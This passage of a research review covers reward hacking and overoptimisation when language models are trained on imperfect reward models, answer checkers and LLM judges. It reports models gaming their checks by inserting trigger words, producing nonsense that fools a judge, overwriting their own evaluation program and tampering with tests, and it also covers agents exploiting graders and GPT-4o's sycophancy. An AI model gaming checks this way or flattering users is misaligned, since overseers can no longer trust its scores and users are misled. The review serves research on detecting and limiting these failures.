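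Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings, though only for very gentle optimisation. They prove that under tilting, the gain in quality for small KL is approximately

gain = A × d + B × d²

where d is again √KL. This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A equals √2 × ρ × σ, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality and σ is the standard deviation of quality. B depends on how good the outputs with extreme scores are, which the correlation does not reveal. Two metrics with the same correlation can therefore have different curves.

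The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of a set of rated texts and predicted the gain on the rest. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and other people's as true quality. For translations, the predicted gain at 0.10 nats was off by 0.085 on average, compared with an average real gain of 0.852. Using A alone raised the error to 0.130. The results for summaries were similar, but for stories B helped little.

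This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the start of the curve from a few hundred ratings, but it is weak evidence about the peak, because even best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19. In addition, tilting only gave more weight to some existing texts. When the team trained a real model, its gain was about half what tilting predicted at the same KL, as measured by a second reward model.

Robotics allows a different check, because a simulator records what the robot did. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robots trained on visual reward models whose success rate rose while one specific kind of failure became more common. An average measure of quality can miss this. Suppose a robot succeeds 50% of the time, fails harmlessly 45% of the time and knocks over a glass 5% of the time. The reward model scores these outcomes 1, 0 and 1.2. Tilting then gives:

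| Strength of tilting (t) | Success | Harmless failure | Glass knocked over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 3 | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| 20 | 15% | 0% | 85% |

At t = 3, a developer who tracks only the success rate sees a large improvement, although the robot knocks over three times as many glasses. With more optimisation, the same error ruins the success rate too. *CriticHack* likewise describes the growing failure and the eventual fall in overall quality as two parts of one continuum.

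*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found related behaviour in robots, where best-of-n increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high as n increased. For language models, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again found that quality rose and then fell with increasing n.

### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse model

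Larger and better-trained proxies raised the peak, but the most accurate proxy is not always the best one to train on. Cer and colleagues had already found this when tuning translation systems, and later work has found it with some reward models.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions. They saved reward models at many stages of training, with accuracies of 49 to 69% for relevance, 64 to 77% for factuality and 44 to 70% for completeness. For all three, the best language model was trained with a reward model of moderate accuracy.

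Two problems weaken this result. The reward models that judged the language models were only 70 to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best ones used in training. The researchers also looked for the best result among many moderately accurate reward models and a single most accurate one, so one of the many could easily have come first by luck even if accuracy helped a little. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but their experiments do not test this explanation.

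*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more convincing explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two outputs it scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the outputs a model is likely to write get nearly the same score, training has almost nothing to reinforce.

Suppose a model gives three answers equally often, with true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Reward model A scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it orders every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. Suppose also that one training step multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score − average score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After one step, A raises the average quality from 1 to 1.007, and B raises it to 1.20.

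Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the spread of scores over a language model's own outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise quality by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The same reward model can have high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so no single reward model is best for all of them.

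They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with another reward model as the gold standard. These are four of the rewards they trained it on:

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold model with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

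The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly but raised quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with the gold model also raised quality less than training with one of its proxies. After one pass, the gain in quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on outputs from the model being trained. Its correlation with a simple average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94.

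These correlations seem to come from only six reward models, and much of the negative figure is due to the squeezed one, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. They note that accuracy can be more useful in other sets of reward models. Some training methods should also reduce the problem. GRPO, for instance, standardises scores, so A would no longer be at a disadvantage in the example with three answers. But the researchers report that their theory's implications held for GRPO too.

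Accuracy matters more as training continues. Quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect proxies than with the gold model, and could sometimes fall. Training with more accurate reward models usually reached a given quality at a lower KL. Accuracy on other models' outputs was a poor guide, because reward models that were accurate there but inaccurate on the trained model's own outputs tended to cause reward hacking. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in quality.

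For best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, even if its scores are close together. A developer could therefore reasonably use one reward model to train a language model and another to choose among its answers.

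## When the score comes from tests, answer checkers or language-model judges

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model for correct answers without a reward model of human preferences. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and GRPO or a similar algorithm makes the passing answers more likely. Most open reasoning models now learn this way. When no program can check an answer, as with medical advice, developers have a language model judge it, often against written criteria.

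A checker can pass a wrong answer (a false accept) or fail a correct one (a false reject). In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of these errors and conclude that their rate matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them.

### How checkers err

An answer checker for mathematics extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject a correct one written in an unexpected form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3.

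In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but on average 14% of the correct answers failed. Correct answers from stronger models failed more often, because those models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated.

How often a checker rejects correct answers depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes an audit that uses rewritten answers provably equal to the reference, so every rejection must be an error. Gupta and Joshi report that in an audit of this kind, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. *TinyV* (2025) names ordinary words in the answer or the reference as the main cause of false rejections.

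Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because the tests may not cover the inputs on which a program fails. SWE-bench Verified uses tests from real software projects, yet for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Tests written by language models can also be too strict. In one set of repair tests, 61.9% rejected even the reference solution. A proof that passes the Lean proof checker does prove the formal statement, so the remaining risk is that the statement does not express the intended problem.

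Language models can recognise equivalent answers that fixed rules miss, but they usually accept more wrong answers. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues measured 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts for a rule-based checker. A language-model checker had 16.2% false rejects and 33.6% false accepts.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let a be the share of wrong answers that pass and b the share of correct answers that fail. If a model is correct with probability c, a correct answer contributes c × (1 − b) to its expected reward and a wrong one contributes (1 − c) × a. Adding these gives

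expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

Suppose a checker passes a fraction a of wrong answers and fails a fraction b of correct ones. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a model that is correct 40% of the time passes 38% of the time, and one that is correct 60% of the time passes 52% of the time. The 20-point improvement shrinks to 14 points, but the better model still gets the higher reward. Training favours correct answers as long as a + b is below 1. At exactly 1, correct and wrong answers pass equally often, so the reward carries no information about correctness. Above 1, training favours wrong answers.

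Policy-gradient training subtracts the average reward, which removes the constant a and leaves the signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. By this measure, Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker keeps 90% of the signal and their language-model checker keeps 50%.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is then

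(1 − a − b) / √(q × (1 − q))

where q is the pass rate. This makes false accepts especially costly on hard problems. Suppose only 10% of answers are correct. Without errors the difference is 3.33. If 70% of correct answers fail, it drops to 1.76, but if 70% of wrong answers pass, it drops to 0.68, even though 1 − a − b is 0.3 in both cases. When wrong answers never pass, a pass is rare and certain evidence of success, whereas a checker that passes most answers gives a rare correct answer little chance to stand out.

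Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs while adding artificial errors to the test results. Accuracy rose when the false-accept and false-reject rates summed to less than 1 and fell when they summed to more than 1. When the sum was 0.7, the model reached 16.0% accuracy if most errors were false rejects and 14.6% if most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% without errors.

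A model trained with a noisy checker does not always catch up with one trained with a perfect checker, although the theory predicts that it eventually will. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that for two small Qwen models solving school mathematics problems, an accuracy gap persisted even when the researchers sampled many more answers per problem.

A KL penalty is one possible reason for such gaps. Training with the penalty can at best multiply the starting odds of a correct answer by e^(t × (1 − a − b)), where a larger t means a weaker penalty. If t is 4, a model that starts at 20% accuracy can reach 93% with a perfect checker but only 65% when a + b is 0.5, however long it trains.

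Developers who know a and b can correct the reward:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, but the division magnifies random variation. GRPO standardises rewards, which would cancel the correction if it came first, so the correction has to come afterwards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) assumes that a + b is below 1 and estimates the two rates from a small set of checked answers. Cai and colleagues also developed a version that needs only b. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the checker rejected certain formats, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

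### One wrong answer that always passes

The formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that correct answers pass 80% of the time and one kind of wrong answer, an exploit, always passes. The exploit then has a higher expected reward than a correct answer, 1 compared with 0.8.

Suppose a model's answers are initially 50% correct, 1% exploits and 49% ordinary wrong answers, which always fail. In a simplified version of training, each update multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(expected reward), then rescales the probabilities to total 100%.

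| Updates | Correct answers | Exploits | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 41% |
| 5 | 93% | 5% | 80% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% | 83% |
| 20 | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| 30 | 11% | 89% | 98% |

The pass rate keeps rising, while true accuracy peaks after about five updates and then collapses. A test of the checker before training would have looked reassuring, since only one wrong answer in 50 passed and a + b was 0.22. But training removes ordinary wrong answers first, so exploits make up a growing share of those that remain, and a rises. Accuracy peaks exactly when a reaches 0.80 and a + b reaches 1. The formula therefore still gives the right direction at each moment, but only if the error rates are measured on the model's current answers.

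The false rejects also contribute to the collapse. If correct answers always passed, they and the exploits would grow equally fast, and the model would settle at 98% accuracy.

### Experiments with biased checkers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on long sums with decimals, where a program can always compute the true answer. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker.

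| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Slower learning, mostly with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true value | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early, at 64.3% |
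| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

(The two percentages come from Gupta and Joshi, who give 85.6% for the comparable run with a perfect checker.)

Models could work around a checker that wrongly rejected correct answers. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

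False accepts also stopped the model from learning, but in a different way. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every answer passed by about step 50, so the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The two trigger words had such different effects because the model learned a style of answer along with each word. It put "Certainly" in front of its usual working, which was mostly correct, but with "python" it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger. A positive value means that these outputs are, on average, better than the other answers to the same question. Triggers that were common at the start tended to cause collapse if their value was negative, and usually only halted progress if it was positive. Rare triggers with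 a negative value tended to disappear before training could reinforce them.

The researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. Final accuracy was worse, even though the checker made fewer false accepts at first. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

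Huang and colleagues saw the same kind of failure with real checkers, whereas the previous study used a simple task and artificial errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, either alone or backed up by a language model that rechecked the answers the rules rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the backup, the best average score on six benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone.

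The researchers then fine-tuned the backup model to judge answers better. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and was right more often when it accepted an answer. But it worked less well as a reward, with a best score of 55.6. After about 450 training steps, its rewards surged while those from GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a more reliable judge, fell steeply, because the model being trained had learned to submit single symbols or long strings of nonsense. The reported scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the damage to a developer who keeps the last one.

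A different language-model checker, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was not exploited in this way. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to affect the verdict. The ordinary backup model was also easy to fool in separate tests, although it was not exploited during training. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to find the checker's flaws. If so, the same checker could fail when used to train a stronger model.

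Other false accepts are harmless because the model never learns to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20 points. The share of false accepts did not grow over 800 steps.

Giving a model access to its own tests is riskier. When Phi-4-mini, another small model, could overwrite the program that evaluated it, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts by the end and actually solved only 1.2% of the problems. Results varied more in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, where two of eight models learned to tamper with their tests through reinforcement learning alone. Models can also learn to tamper from examples. After six models were trained to imitate worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained tampering, two began to tamper within 100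 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true success rate collapsed.

### Judge models with written criteria

For tasks such as medical advice, developers write a rubric, or list of criteria, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. One criterion might be that the answer tells a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. The reward is typically the weighted share of the criteria met.

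A more accurate judge fixes the problem of wrongly credited criteria, but not a rubric that leaves out something important. Gupta and Joshi separate these problems in an experiment. During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend. Yet when judges compared answers without the rubric, they still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

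Judges often react to the form of an answer. Some accept replies with no content, or reward confident openings and text that only resembles careful reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues tested judges with such replies, the average false-accept rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In the same study, a model trained against a judge with this weakness ended up producing nothing but the same empty opening phrase in 94% of its outputs.

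A model can train for some time before it starts exploiting such a flaw. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

In one comparison, judges that reason before grading were harder to exploit, but the model trained against them learned to write answers that the stronger judge used for evaluation also overrated. That model won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. As with judges that favour outputs they selected, the problem could not be seen in the final score.

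### Whether the score causes the gain

A model may improve after training on a metric without having learned anything from it. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Choshen and colleagues suggested that observed gains in machine translation might occur because training makes the model concentrate more on outputs it already favoured, an effect unrelated to the reward.

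In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models by replacing the correct reward with uninformative or wrong ones. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
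| Nothing (a coin toss for each answer) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss raised the score by 21.4 points, so a developer who saw only the first row would wrongly credit the checker with all 29.1. With OLMo2-7B, however, only the correct reward brought gains, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with uninformative rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were uninformative. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The switch to code can therefore explain only about half of the 21.4-point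 gain, unless training also improved accuracy within each group.

Rewards assigned by coin toss should raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping upsets this balance. If the ratio of new to old probability is clipped at 1.2, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a word's probability from 2% to more than 2.4%, but a word at 90% never reaches the limit because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Random rewards could then strengthen the model's existing tendencies, which helps only if those tendencies are good.

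In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They calculate that the clipping effect is too small to act as a useful learning signal. Clipping made the models more confident, but confidence alone did not improve accuracy. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, not only Qwen's mathematics models.

According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main cause is that Qwen's training data already included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems in a benchmark published after its release. The researchers then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable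 improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

This is strong evidence that MATH-500 exaggerates the benefit of random rewards for Qwen. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest held after the models' training data ended, also suggest this. Weak and uninformative rewards changed accuracy there by only −0.4 to 4.5 points. Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the gains in Llama, which could complete few of the test problems. Long sums require a narrower skill than competition problems, so the arithmetic experiment does not rule out other effects.

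Low starting scores may also explain some of the gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, so part of the improvement came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

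*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers and rewards. Results also differed sharply depending on whether prompts of random text included a mathematics instruction. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on both the model's earlier training and the prompt.

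These findings also matter for the experiments on noisy checkers, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model used a Qwen model. For example, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. In a control with half of the rewards reversed, so that a + b was 1, the model learned nothing, which suggests that the gain at 40% came from the remaining signal. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

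### User feedback as a reward in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

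The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but users also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user results.

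The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI's trials track measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the trial. This resembles metric interference in translation, except that the metric here was human feedback, which can also be a poor proxy for what is good for users.

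OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new reward. The account is therefore good evidence that the tests missed the fault, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs ratings contributed to it.

### How often current agents cheat

Some agents now pass a test without doing the task as intended, for example by searching for the solution or probing the evaluation software. If nobody notices, the result is a false accept. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts, in which the models exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

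These rates are for the study's own tasks and could be quite different in ordinary use. They also do not explain why some models cheat more than others, since finished models differ in many aspects of their training.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute's researchers found no relation between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated, and they suspect that training and alignment techniques are the cause. That explanation is broader than faulty rewards. Showing that faulty rewards caused the cheating would take an experiment that changes only the reward. When users challenged the models about breaking the rules, fewer than half of the models said it was wrong.

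## Ways to limit the damage from metric errors

Developers usually have no perfect metric, so they look for safer ways to use an imperfect one. They can combine several scorers, limit how far training moves the model, update the scorer as the model changes, and use human judgement where it helps most. Each remedy works mainly against certain kinds of error.

### Combining several scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces their independent errors. Suppose quality and each scorer's error both have a standard deviation of 10 points. One scorer then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Averaging five scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises the correlation to 0.91. But if half of each scorer's error variance comes from mistakes they all share, averaging reduces only the other half. Five scorers then reach 0.79, and even an unlimited number can't exceed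 0.82.

The same limit applies to training, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. When a model is trained with n scorers drawn at random from a larger population, its quality approaches that of a model trained on the population's average score, and the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. If that average score is biased, the trained model is too.

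An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles by repeating Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement among people.

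They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With the last two, an output scores well only if all five scorers rate it highly. If one scorer overrates a flawed output by 70 points, the mean still overrates it by 14, and training can keep increasing that scorer's error. The minimum overrates an output only if all five scorers do. But it is also noisier than the mean. In the example with five independent scorers, the minimum has a correlation of 0.83 with quality, compared with 0.91 for the mean.

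With best-of-n, ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Quality did not fall with the cautious methods up to 12,500 candidates, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods alone reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no visible loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

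Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model share too many errors, so they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time.

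Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, on average. Using an ensemble of reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models shared pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so all three figures may be too high.

Some errors remained even when the reward models were pretrained separately. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Training for general quality doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy removed many of their numbers. The ensemble did not penalise these changes because its members all scored them as improvements. Disagreement among reward models is a useful warning of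 errors on outputs similar to their training data, but on very different outputs they can all be wrong in the same way.

Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute by giving one reward model three output layers. This performed about as well as three separate reward models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. But the gold standard was a larger model from the same family, so the experiment could easily miss errors that the whole family shares.

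Scorers that work on different principles should share fewer errors. That is probably why adding BERTScore repaired Yan and colleagues' training on BLEURT, and why WALAR's language and alignment checks helped. MO-GRPO showed that such scores also need a common scale, or one will dominate.

### Penalising distance from the original model

A KL penalty changes the goal of training to

average score − λ × KL

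The best possible model for this goal is the original model, exponentially tilted with strength t = 1/λ, so each point the metric mistakenly adds to an output's score multiplies that output's probability by e^(1/λ). This factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and 55 when λ is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact loss of quality that results and show that the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

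The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, which is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it acted much like early stopping. Kwa and colleagues showed that it can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. They searched for hugely overrated outputs by optimising text against Starling 7B, an open reward model. The best text they found was so unlikely that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.03. This is reassuring about Starling 7B, although a stronger search might find worse cases.

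Light-tailed errors alone do not make the penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. In their example without independence, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average get random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The metric is right on average at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors. As the penalty weakens, expected quality therefore levels off at one standard deviation above average (the paper incorrectly gives the limit as zero). Real errors seem to depend on quality, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall.

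*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence. KL averages log(P/P₀) over the new model's outputs, while chi-squared averages P/P₀ − 1, so it puts a much heavier penalty on outputs that were very rare in the original model. In the earlier example, a model that wrote one-in-a-trillion outputs 0.1% of the time had a KL of only 0.02 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million.

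This penalty comes with a guarantee. If r is the correlation between score and quality under the original model, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the score by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true quality has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so quality may have fallen. A developer can calculate the bound without seeing true quality, but must know r.

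For systems that act over many steps, the paper also changes what the penalty compares. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program rewarded for saving money on insulin can give slightly less at each step. Each decision looks much like the original program's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore compare how often each program reaches each situation and takes each action there. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

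| Training | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | – |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | – |

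For glucose control, nearly all of the difference in results came from comparing situations as well as actions. For the chat model, the two comparisons are equivalent, and the advantage of chi-squared over KL is small compared with the variation between runs. The "true" reward for chat was only a larger reward model. In every column, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. In the pandemic simulation, even the best of these penalties achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

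### Stopping early with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a rule for stopping training before true reward can fall. They treat the proxy and the true reward as directions in space, and assume the developer knows the largest possible angle θ between them. Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches the limit of what is possible, for example because a robot already spends all its time in one room. Training then has to turn and follow that boundary, where the proxy still rises, but by less for the same distance moved.

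The rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below half its maximum. Beyond that point, at least one true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall.

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and random networks of situations. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule is designed for the worst possible true reward and most other possible true rewards would have kept rising.

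The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ. The rule also requires the developer to measure how often the policy reaches each situation, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. The study did not test the rule on a language model. For language models, a more practical approach is to have people compare a few checkpoints during training.

### Renewing the scorer during training

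Penalties and stopping rules keep the model close to outputs that the scorer can rate reliably. The alternative is to retrain the scorer on the new outputs. This works best against flaws that the model has learned to exploit, because training makes them more common and so easier to find. A sample of 100 outputs can easily miss a flaw that occurs in 1% of the model's outputs, but once training has raised the share to 20%, a sample of 20 has only a 1% chance of missing it. People who label the current model's outputs will then see the flaw often enough for their labels to correct the scorer.

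Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's experiments with repeated relabelling support this, although a model supplied their labels. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried a cheaper version in *RIVAL*, which trains a translation model and its reward model against each other. They first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's English translations of Chinese video subtitles to those of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. It was 99.5% accurate on such pairs, but when they used it to train Qwen, Qwen learned to add content that was not in the source. The reward kept rising, but by GPT-4o's grades, Qwen's translations first caught up with GPT-4o's and then fell behind again.

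High accuracy was little protection because the reward model had only learned to recognise the original Qwen's translations. RIVAL therefore repeats two steps:

1. Train the reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to the current model's, with some older outputs mixed in.
2. Train the translation model to raise its score from the updated reward model.

| Model | Average grade from GPT-4o | CometKiwi |
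|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Reward model updated once | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Reward model updated twice | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first update clearly helped, but after the second, GPT-4o's grade fell while the CometKiwi score kept rising. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward left the model too much freedom. In separate experiments on news translation, they had the reward model predict BLEU as well. For Chinese–English, the translation model trained this way reached 33.42 BLEU after two updates, compared with 26.73 without the BLEU prediction, and its CometKiwi score was also slightly higher.

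GPT-4o wrote the example translations and also graded the subtitle results, so some of the gain may come from imitating its style. RIVAL also assumes that GPT-4o's translation is always the better one. Once the trained model starts to produce some better translations, this assumption teaches the reward model to penalise them. Fresh human labels would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to pay for them in every round.

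### What a human check costs

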